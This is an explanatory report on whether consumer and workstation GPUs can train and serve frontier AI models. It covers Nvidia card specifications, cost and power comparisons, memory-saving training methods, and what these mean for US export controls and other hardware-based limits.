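# Consumer GPUs for frontier AI training and inference, and what they mean for hardware-based controls

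## Consumer graphics cards, AI workloads and hardware-based controls

A consumer graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a personal computer and carries a graphics processing unit (GPU) and its own memory. Manufacturers sell these cards to individuals, mainly for playing video games. A GPU applies the same arithmetic operation to many numbers at once. This suits video games, where the color of every pixel comes from a similar small calculation, repeated millions of times per frame. It also suits neural networks, because training or running one consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processing cores can share that work. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 21,760 cores, each much simpler than the tens of cores in an ordinary processor.

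People have used gaming cards for AI since the current wave of research began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two of them. The practice now matters to governments because the United States tries to slow China's AI development by restricting exports of the most capable AI chips, and those restrictions have largely exempted gaming cards.

### Three classes of card

Consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 fit a desktop computer and use the kind of memory chip found in all graphics cards. Workstation cards are for professionals who do engineering design, film effects or AI development at a desk. They often have the same GPU as a gaming card but more memory. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 has the same core count as the RTX 5090, 84 gigabytes of error-correcting memory and a power draw of 600 watts (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*).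 Chinese buyers are paying about $11,400 per card, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

Data-center GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B300, run around the clock in large groups of servers. They have faster memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor, and much faster links to neighboring GPUs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that this memory alone often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

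A high-end consumer card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, produced before the release of GPT-5. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025, and expected the gap to widen to about five times by 2035. The price estimate and the 2025 speed estimate imply that three gaming cards could replace one data-center GPU for under a third of the money, not counting servers, networking and electricity. Part of the speed gap is due to commercial policy. Nvidia earns more when companies buy the more expensive product, and it has deliberately limited the AI performance of some gaming cards.

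Nvidia also separates the classes by contract, through the license for the driver software that a card needs to work. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (December 2017) reported that the company had added a ban on data-center use to the license for GeForce, its gaming brand. One Nvidia license text makes an exception for blockchain processing. The general driver license dated February 25, 2025 has no such exception, and it states that GeForce and Titan software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". That clause does not cover workstation drivers. The agreement does not define "datacenter", so it is unclear how many gaming computers in one room would breach it. A user in breach automatically loses the license and must destroy all copies of the driver, but Nvidia can enforce this only if it learns of the breach. IAPS listed the license as a practical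 obstacle to using gaming cards at scale, along with their awkward shape for servers and the lack of support and warranty. It judged all of these manageable for a buyer willing to do substantial engineering work.

### Training and inference

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Training finds good values for them. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. One billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits (a common format is BF16), 1 gigabyte at 8 bits (FP8) and half a gigabyte at 4 bits (FP4). Chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers, though somewhat less accurately.

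In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a long stream of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually followed more likely. Developers track progress with loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

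In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces its own attempts at a task, such as a proof or a computer program, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that do this need to communicate less with each other than machines used for pretraining. Kryś and colleagues therefore consider this stage particularly well suited to scattered hardware.

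Inference means running the trained model to produce output, one token after another. A single answer takes far less computing than a training run, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people all day. Inference also needs less coordination between cards, since two cards can serve different users without exchanging data. According to Stan, the Chinese companies that have ordered the RTX Pro 5500 plan to use it mainly for inference.

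The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the number of them per second. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a simple rule gives the cost of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. The forward pass, which computes a prediction, takes 2 FLOP because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, because it has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate results that fed into them. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length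 of the text. Many large models, unlike dense ones, split their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token, so only the parameters in use count.

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish in 1.2 million seconds, or about two weeks. The same card would take about 32,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

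Developers of large models therefore spread each run over thousands of GPUs. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train at the same time, each on its own share of the text. Each copy updates its parameters, and the copies then synchronize. The speed of synchronization depends on how quickly the chips can exchange data.

### What "frontier" means in late 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many tests, with 166 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came behind it.

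The amount of computing needed to train such models is less certain, because companies usually keep it secret. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates it from outside, found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

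The disclosure is more reliable than an outside guess because Anthropic can read its own training records, but it covers only "most" of one company's models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the wording allows for the company's largest models to have used more, and that the precision of the operations is unknown. Precision matters because a chip takes at most half as long to do an 8-bit operation as a 16-bit one. A sensible working figure for a frontier model in late 2026 is 10²⁶ FLOP, with the largest runs probably several times higher.

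With more training compute, developers can train a larger model on more text, and for years that reliably produced a better model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on regulation, therefore treats larger runs as a sign of higher capability and so of higher risk. The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output.

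Models with similar pretraining can still differ in capability. According to Anthropic figures reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The three Sonnet models are the clearer evidence, since comparisons between companies are rough when each measures loss on its own text and test settings vary.

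Better methods also reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, by several-fold each year and possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At a threefold yearly decline, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed stock of cards therefore becomes more useful for training over time, although the frontier also advances.

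Chips also contribute to capability outside the final training run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that a finished model's measured capability changes when it can use more computing power on a task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an estimate that most of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went into experiments. A country or company short of chips therefore tests fewer ideas and completes fewer tasks, whatever the size of its biggest training run.

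### Three kinds of control

Some laws regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two examples: the EU AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware-based controls apply a step earlier, to the chips.

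Export thresholds are the most widely used hardware-based control. A government picks a specification and requires a license to ship any chip above a set value to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge, relies chiefly on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS also considers a chip's intended use. When IAPS wrote, high-end gaming cards could go to China under an exception, at the discretion of BIS, because Nvidia had not "designed or marketed" them for data centers. IAPS advised keeping that distinction for now, since chip designers can work around almost any technical definition. According to Stan, the B300 currently may not go to China, the H200 needs case-by-case approval, and the RTX Pro 5500 complies with the rules.

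Another approach builds the control into the product. The chip, its firmware or its driver can slow down certain calculations, report the chip's location, or stop working unless someone renews a permission. Unlike an export rule, such a function stays with the card after the sale. But the owner has physical access to the card and can look for a way to disable the control.

Limits on clusters apply to chips that work together. A rule might cap how many chips an operator may connect, or require owners of large clusters to register them and cloud companies to check who their customers are and what they run. This approach depends on large clusters being hard to hide, and Kryś and colleagues note that the biggest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts. They also describe the obvious way to evade such limits, which they call compute structuring. A developer splits one run into smaller jobs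 at several cloud providers, so that no provider sees the whole run.

Buying in bulk puts the most strain on export thresholds. The computing available for a training run is

total FLOP = number of cards × peak FLOP/s per card × utilization × seconds

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves. An export threshold limits only the peak speed of each card. A buyer who has to accept cards a third as fast can order three times as many, and if utilization holds up, the run finishes on the same day. Utilization may not hold up, because cards with little memory and slow links spend time waiting for data. Nor is the supply of cards unlimited.

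IAPS simulated a Chinese effort to stockpile gaming cards and concluded that China could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years. These would provide enough computing power to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier, and probably no more than a fifth as much as the chips China makes itself. IAPS did not anticipate orders for millions of workstation cards with 84 gigabytes each. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain important, because new training methods change how developers can arrange their chips without reducing how many they need. But they suggest that regulators also consider memory bandwidth and the networking equipment inside servers, which peak speed does not capture. If buyers can combine permitted cards, the effect of a limit on each chip depends on how much speed, memory and communication a developer gives up by using many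 weaker cards instead of fewer powerful ones.

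## How fast consumer cards compute, and what that costs

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it would complete per second if its arithmetic units were never idle. For AI work, nearly all of that speed comes from tensor cores, small units inside the GPU that multiply tables of numbers. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which counts as 2 FLOP per clock cycle. A tensor core multiplies two small tables and adds the result to a running total in a single instruction, as Nvidia describes it. The peak is a simple product:

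peak FLOP/s = tensor cores × FLOP per core per cycle × cycles per second

The RTX 5090 has 680 tensor cores running at 2.407 billion cycles per second. In BF16, each core performs 128 FLOP per cycle, so the card reaches 680 × 128 × 2.407×10⁹ = 209.5 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). Its 21,760 ordinary cores together reach 104.8 TFLOP/s.

The gaming cards' speeds in the table below come from Nvidia's description of the chips. The H200 figures come from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on training a small language model with RTX 5090s. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200. Nvidia lists Rubin, its current top data-center GPU, as available.

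| Card | Year | BF16 (TFLOP/s) | FP8 (TFLOP/s) | FP4 (TFLOP/s) | Power (watts) | FP8 TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 2022 | 165.2 | 330.3 | none | 450 | 0.73 |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 2025 | 209.5 | 419 | 1,676 | 575 | 0.73 |
| RTX Pro 6000 (workstation) | 2025 | 503.8 | 1,007.6 | 2,015.2 | 600 | 1.68 |
| H200 (data center) | 2024 | 989.5 | 1,979 | none | 700 | 2.83 |
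| Rubin (data center) | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800 | 9.7 |

The H200 is 4.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090 in both BF16 and FP8. Rubin's wattage is what Nvidia assumes in its datasheet for a server version with four GPUs. Nvidia describes the datasheet's Rubin figures as preliminary.

All the speeds in the table are dense, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Marketing material often gives sparse figures. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero if two of every four neighboring parameters are zero, which doubles the theoretical rate on gaming cards. The product page for the *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillion operations per second), which is the sparse FP4 rate and 16 times the card's dense BF16 speed. Rubin's headline speed of 50,000 TFLOP/s for FP4 inference is also sparse. The parameters of a model in training rarely contain zeros in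 the required pattern, so the dense figure is the useful one.

Even dense peaks overstate the benefit of lower precision. Luo and colleagues ran 72% of their operations in FP8 and kept the more sensitive 28% in BF16. The peak for that mixture is

1 / (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s

which is 1.56 times the BF16 peak, although FP8 on its own is twice as fast. The measured speedup on a model with 1.7 billion parameters was only 1.36, partly because converting numbers to 8 bits takes time. The FP8 models were also very slightly worse, and the team estimated that making up the difference would take about 2% more computing.

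### The halved accumulation rate

Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of many products, often thousands. The tensor core adds them to a running total, the accumulator, which can have more bits than the inputs. A 16-bit accumulator (FP16) holds 11 significant binary digits. Above 2,048 it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 0.9 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, even if repeated a thousand times. A 32-bit accumulator has 24 significant digits and reaches this limit only at about 16.8 million.

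Losing precision in accumulation is a serious problem in training because the backward pass adds up many small contributions for each parameter. If the accumulator drops them, every update is slightly wrong, and a long run makes hundreds of thousands of updates. Developers therefore normally train with 32-bit accumulation.

Nvidia halves the speed of 16-bit multiplication on its gaming cards when the results are summed in a 32-bit accumulator. The RTX 5090 multiplies FP16 numbers at 419 TFLOP/s with a 16-bit accumulator and at 209.5 with a 32-bit one. Nvidia lists only the slower rate for BF16, the usual training format. The RTX Pro 6000 uses the same chip design, called GB202, but Nvidia lists it at 503.8 TFLOP/s with either accumulator. With a 32-bit accumulator, that is 256 FLOP per tensor core per cycle, against 128 on the RTX 5090. The RTX 3090 and 4090 have the same limit and the matching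 workstation cards do not, so the practice goes back to at least 2020. Luo and colleagues call the limit artificial, and the comparison between cards with the same chip design supports this.

Gamers lose very little, because most of the work of drawing a frame runs on the ordinary cores, which keep their full speed. Games use the tensor cores mainly for DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening images and generating extra frames with a trained neural network. A small rounding error in DLSS might shift the shade of a pixel for a fraction of a second. Language-model inference can also often tolerate a 16-bit accumulator, because it has no parameter updates in which errors could build up, so the halving affects inference less than training.

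The limit does not apply to FP4. In FP4 the RTX 5090 reaches 83% of the RTX Pro 6000's speed, as its fewer cores and lower clock speed would predict, compared with 42% in BF16. The RTX 5090's FP4 speed is therefore four times its FP8 speed and not far below the FP8 speed of the H200, which has no FP4 mode. If a developer can train a model well in FP4, most of the RTX 5090's disadvantage against the H200 in raw arithmetic disappears. Rubin, which supports FP4, is still 21 times faster than the RTX 5090.

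### Cost per FLOP

The cost of computing depends on speed and hourly price:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × 3,600 / price per hour

Luo and colleagues price the RTX 5090, a gaming card, at $0.31 an hour and the H200 at $4.00. At those prices, a dollar buys 4.9×10¹⁸ FP8 FLOP on the RTX 5090 and 1.8×10¹⁸ on the H200, so each operation costs about 2.7 times as much on the H200.

But the two prices cover different things. The H200 price is what a public rental platform charged on August 16, 2026, and rent has to cover the owner's building, staff, idle hours and profit. The RTX 5090 price is the team's own spending on hardware and electricity, spread over five years of constant use. The team had no comparable market rent because Nvidia's license terms keep the card off most public rental platforms. The team adds that some private providers confirmed similar prices, though the footnote calls the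 card "RTX 5000".

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. Electricity for one card costs about 6 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves 25 cents for hardware. If the hardware lasts three years instead of five, the hourly price rises to about $0.48 and the advantage over the H200 falls from 2.7 to 1.8. If the cards also stand idle 30% of the time, the price rises to $0.66 and the advantage falls to 1.3. The RTX 5090's advantage is smaller against the H100, which has the H200's arithmetic speed but less memory and which the same paper lists at $3.25 an hour. That advantage starts at 2.2 and almost disappears if the cards last three years and stand idle 30% of the time.

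The RTX Pro 6000 allows a fairer comparison, because its price of $1.89 an hour is also a market rental price from the same date. It delivers 1.9×10¹⁸ FP8 FLOP per dollar, 8% more than the H200 and 12% less than the H100. The workstation card therefore has no clear price advantage when all the cards are rented. Most of the factor of 2.7 probably comes from comparing an owner's costs with a rental price, and from the low price of gaming cards when the team bought them.

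Buyers can no longer count on that low price. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. By November 8, 2026, Amazon was advertising one at $7,679.80, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP*, and third-party sellers had asked as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. To offer more FP8 speed per dollar than the RTX 5090, an H200 would have to cost less than about $9,400 if the 5090 sold at its launch price, or less than about $36,000 if it sold at the Amazon price.

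IAPS estimated that high-end consumer cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center GPUs. That advantage was real at the time, but it depended on a retail price that is no longer available. If gaming cards become 3.8 times more expensive, as the RTX 5090 has, and data-center prices stay the same, the range falls to 0.8 to 1.6 times.

The RTX Pro 5500 may now be a better buy for training than the RTX 5090, at the roughly $11,400 that Chinese buyers pay. Both cards have 680 tensor cores, according to TechRadar. If Nvidia does not limit the Pro 5500's accumulation rate, as it did not on earlier workstation cards, and the card runs at a similar clock speed, it should reach about 838 TFLOP/s in FP8. That would be about $14 per TFLOP/s, compared with $18 for an RTX 5090 at the November price and $5 at the launch price. TechRadar says the extra memory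 explains far too little of the price gap between the two cards. For buyers who want to train models, twice the RTX 5090's speed would explain some of the gap.

### Power, servers and networking

The RTX 5090 uses almost four times as much energy per FP8 operation as the H200 and about 13 times as much as Rubin. At peak FP8 speed and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a job of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 381,000 kilowatt-hours on RTX 5090s ($38,000), 98,000 on H200s ($9,800) and 29,000 on Rubin GPUs ($2,900). The RTX 5090 electricity cost is less than a fifth of the $205,000 that the job would cost at $0.31 per card-hour, so electricity alone does not cancel a large saving on hardware.

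Power matters more when a site has a fixed supply. With 10 megawatts for the GPUs alone, an operator could run about 17,400 RTX 5090s with a combined FP8 peak of 7×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 14,300 H200s with 28×10¹⁸, or 5,600 Rubin GPUs with 97×10¹⁸. Cooling and the rest of each server would take additional power.

Much of the RTX 5090's inefficiency comes from how Nvidia configures the card. Nvidia uses the same chip design in a version of the RTX Pro 6000 limited to 300 watts, which has a listed peak of 877.9 TFLOP/s in FP8. That is 2.9 TFLOP/s per watt, slightly better than the H200. But the listed peak assumes the chip's boost clock, which the card may not sustain under heavy load at 300 watts.

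Slower cards also need more supporting equipment. Matching the peak computing speed of one server with eight H200s takes 38 RTX 5090s, which requires five eight-GPU servers. Each server needs its own processors, memory, power supplies and network adapter, and the network needs more ports and cables. This extra equipment offsets part of the saving on the GPUs.

Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua put an eight-card server at about $1,763 a month, or $106,000 over five years. As a rough breakdown, eight cards would account for $16,000 of that at the launch price, and their electricity for about $20,000. The team may well have paid more for its cards, but even at twice the launch price, about half the total would be unexplained. They say that their costs leave out processors, storage and networking, but the remainder is large enough to suggest that the $0.31 rate includes the server around the cards.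 Networking is probably extra, and a buyer who builds a large cluster has to pay for it.

### A widening gap

By their published specifications, data-center GPUs have become much faster relative to gaming cards since 2022. The table compares the top gaming card with a leading data-center GPU in three periods.

| Period | Gaming card | Data-center GPU | BF16 speed ratio | BF16 speed per watt ratio |
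|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | A100 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 2022–2024 | RTX 4090 | H200 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 2025–2026 | RTX 5090 | Rubin | 19 | 6.1 |

In FP8 the latest ratio is 42, because Nvidia sped up low-precision arithmetic on Rubin far more than BF16. Part of the increase arises because a Rubin GPU is larger than an H200 and draws more than twice the power. The ratio per watt has also grown, but by less.

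Most of the change came within the last year. The RTX 5090 and the data-center GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 servers are both from the Blackwell generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts Rubin's FP4 training speed at 3.5 times Blackwell's, which implies about 10,000 TFLOP/s for the data-center Blackwell chip, or six times the RTX 5090's speed. Rubin is 21 times as fast as the RTX 5090. The same article reports a fivefold gain for inference, but that compares Rubin's sparse speed with the same Blackwell figure.

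Gaming cards have meanwhile advanced slowly. The RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090 in ordinary arithmetic, whereas the RTX 4090 was 132% faster than its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. Tensor-core speed also rose by 27%. Each tensor core still does 128 BF16 FLOP per cycle, as on the RTX 3090, so the gain came from fitting a third more of them on a larger chip. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* reports a rumor that the next gaming generation will not arrive until 2027 at the earliest.

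The hardware gap has widened much sooner than the IAPS forecast for 2035 implied. The numbers are not directly comparable, though, because the forecast covered training large models rather than peak speed. Workstation cards have fallen behind less because they keep the full accumulation rate. The RTX Pro 6000 has half the BF16 speed of an H200 and an eighth of Rubin's.

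## How memory limits the models a card can train

Training a model takes several times as much memory as storing it. A model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 GB in BF16 and fits on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Training the same model in the usual way takes 128 GB, plus memory for intermediate results.

### The 16-byte rule

Four kinds of data take up memory during training. The weights are the model's parameters. The gradients, computed in the backward pass, give the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The optimizer state is a record of earlier gradients that the training software uses to decide how far to move each parameter. The activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses.

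The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With common settings, and leaving out some small corrections, each step with gradient *g* does the following:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

parameter ← parameter − learning rate × m / √v

The average *m* smooths noise in the gradient. Dividing by √v keeps the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients.

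In mixed-precision training, the card multiplies in 16 bits, but the software applies the updates to a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master copy. It needs this copy because a single update is usually tiny compared with the parameter. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again. Adding up the bytes per parameter gives

2 (weights) + 2 (gradients) + 4 (master copy) + 4 (m) + 4 (v) = 16 bytes

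*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for mixed-precision training with Adam. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes because it does not list a 32-bit master copy.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters fills a 32 GB card. The table shows how many cards larger models need, not counting activations.

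| Parameters | Training state | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | RTX Pro 5500 (84 GB) | H200 (141 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 32 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 35 | 14 | 8 |
| 671 billion | 10,736 GB | 336 | 128 | 77 |

The last row is for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. All of its parameters count toward the memory total, including those a given token does not use, because every expert has its own weights, gradients and optimizer state.

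Activations take up additional memory, and they grow with the amount of text a card processes at once. Luo, Gao and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produces 68 GB of activations from a single text of about 16,000 tokens. That is more than half the size of the model's training state.

### Ways to need less memory

In ordinary data parallelism every card holds the full training state, so eight cards can train nothing larger than one card can. Sharding divides the state among the cards, and each card fetches the pieces it lacks when it needs them. Developers can shard only the optimizer state (including the master copy), the gradients as well, or everything. With N cards, each card then holds

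- 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter with a sharded optimizer state,
- 2 + 14/N with sharded gradients too,
- 16/N with everything sharded.

Sharding the optimizer state across eight 32 GB cards raises the largest possible model from 2 billion parameters to 5.8 billion. Sharding the gradients as well raises it to 8.5 billion, and sharding the weights too raises it to 16 billion. Sharding does not affect the quality of the model, but it adds traffic between cards, although Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) note in *LLMQ* that sharding the optimizer state alone adds none.

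Recomputation reduces the activations. The card keeps only the input to each layer during the forward pass and discards the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the card repeats that layer's forward calculation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so the stored inputs for the 16,000-token text take

2 bytes × 16,000 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 4.2 GB

instead of 68 GB, plus about 2 GB for the layer in progress. In exchange, the card does an extra forward pass, which raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or by a third. Moving the activations to the host computer's memory would avoid this, but it is slower. On an RTX 4090, Luo, Gao and colleagues found that recomputing a layer was 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as loading its activations back.

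Lower precision shrinks the state itself. If the software stores the master copy, the gradients and both Adam averages in 16 bits, and uses the master copy as the working weights, the total falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 8. The rounding problem then returns, and LLMQ handles it with stochastic rounding. When an update would take a parameter from 1 to 1.001, the software rounds up to 1.0078 about one time in eight and otherwise leaves the parameter at 1. The result is correct on average, but each step is noisier, which could harm the model over a long training run.

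Converting the multiplications to FP8 saves less memory than one might expect. Schultheis and Alistarh found that it can even increase memory use, because the card needs extra space for converted and rearranged copies of its tables.

Offloading moves training state from the card to the host computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and easier to expand. The card loads one layer at a time over PCIe, the standard link between a card and a computer, and loads the next layer while it calculates. If a layer has P parameters at 2 bytes each, loading it takes 2P/B seconds on a link that carries B bytes per second. The forward pass over T tokens takes 2PT/F seconds on a card that performs F FLOP/s. The calculation therefore hides the loading time if

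T ≥ F / B

For an RTX 4090 with 165 TFLOP/s and a 32 GB/s link, T is about 5,200 tokens. A card can usually process that many tokens at once, especially with recomputation, so offloading works well for training. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because the card must load all the experts in a layer, but each token uses only a few of them.

Offloading uses the host's memory and processor time. Luo, Gao and colleagues' system takes about 20 bytes of host memory per parameter, because it also keeps 32-bit gradients there. The host processor usually runs Adam as well, and an earlier study that they cite measured 9.6 seconds per update for a 32-billion-parameter model. To avoid waiting, some systems start the next step before the update is ready, so each step uses weights that are one update old. In earlier experiments, using these older weights did not harm training.

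Adapting an existing model takes less memory if its original weights stay fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each large matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 32, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB for the weights and 2 to 3 GB for the additions, instead of 128 GB for full training. QLoRA, a variant, stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which cuts their 16 GB to 4 GB.

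*Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) used these methods to adapt a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060, which has 8 GB of memory. Full training would take 24 GB. The best of three runs processed 628 tokens per second and used almost all of the card's memory. The study measured speed and memory but did not compare the adapted model with a fully trained one.

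LoRA can make only a small subset of the possible changes to W, because it expresses the change as the product of two thin matrices. That is often enough to teach an existing model a new task or style. LoRA does not replace pretraining, because a model that starts from random weights has no useful weights to freeze.

### LLMQ, MegaTrain and RoundPipe

Three recent systems combine these methods on gaming cards. LLMQ, from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, trains in FP8 and uses everything above except LoRA. Schultheis and Alistarh describe how each step raised the limit on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB:

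- The basic version could train a model with 0.5 billion parameters but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion.
- Recomputation and a 16-bit optimizer state made room for 1.5 billion, and offloading the optimizer state let the card process 12 texts at once instead of 2.
- Offloading the master copy made 3 billion possible.
- Splitting the two largest remaining calculations into pieces raised the 3-billion model's batch from 10 texts to 24.
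- With such large batches, there was enough time to offload the gradients too. The card then held only two layers at a time and could train 7 billion parameters.

By this point the host needed about 54 GB of memory, close to the limit of a high-end gaming PC. The 5060 Ti processed 1,400 tokens per second at 70% utilization. An RTX 4090 reached 4,300 tokens per second on the same model but only 61% utilization. The 5060 Ti has about a third of the 4090's arithmetic speed and, according to the paper, the same PCIe bandwidth, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data.

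Four RTX 4090s trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 7,800 tokens per second with 54% utilization, and a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second with 51%. Four L40S cards, Nvidia server GPUs with more than twice the 4090's advertised BF16 speed, trained the larger model at 4,200 tokens per second. The paper attributes the small difference to heat or power limits that kept the L40S below its advertised speed.

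The FP8 results are encouraging for short runs. In a test with 1.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the loss in FP8 closely followed the loss in BF16. Fine-tuning two existing models on school mathematics problems also worked about as well in FP8 as in BF16. But Schultheis and Alistarh acknowledge that low-precision methods often succeed in short runs and fail in longer ones. Their longer run, with 30 billion tokens, had no BF16 version for comparison.

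MegaTrain, by Yuan, Sun and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and Lehigh University, takes offloading further by keeping all lasting training state in host memory and using the GPU only to calculate. The card has two buffers for weights, so it can load one layer while it works on another, and it sends gradients back to host memory as soon as they are ready. Without the second buffer, training on a data-center GPU slowed by 31%. One H200 with 1.5 terabytes of host memory could train a model with 120 billion parameters.

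On an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 30.19 TFLOP/s, or 341 tokens per second. That is about 42% of the card's peak with 32-bit accumulation, which is half the 16-bit rate. The paper lists the 16-bit peak of 142 TFLOP/s, which would put utilization at 21%. LLMQ trained a model of the same size in BF16 at 1,300 tokens per second on one RTX 4090. The 4090 has 2.3 times the 3090's speed and, in these tests, had a faster link to the host.

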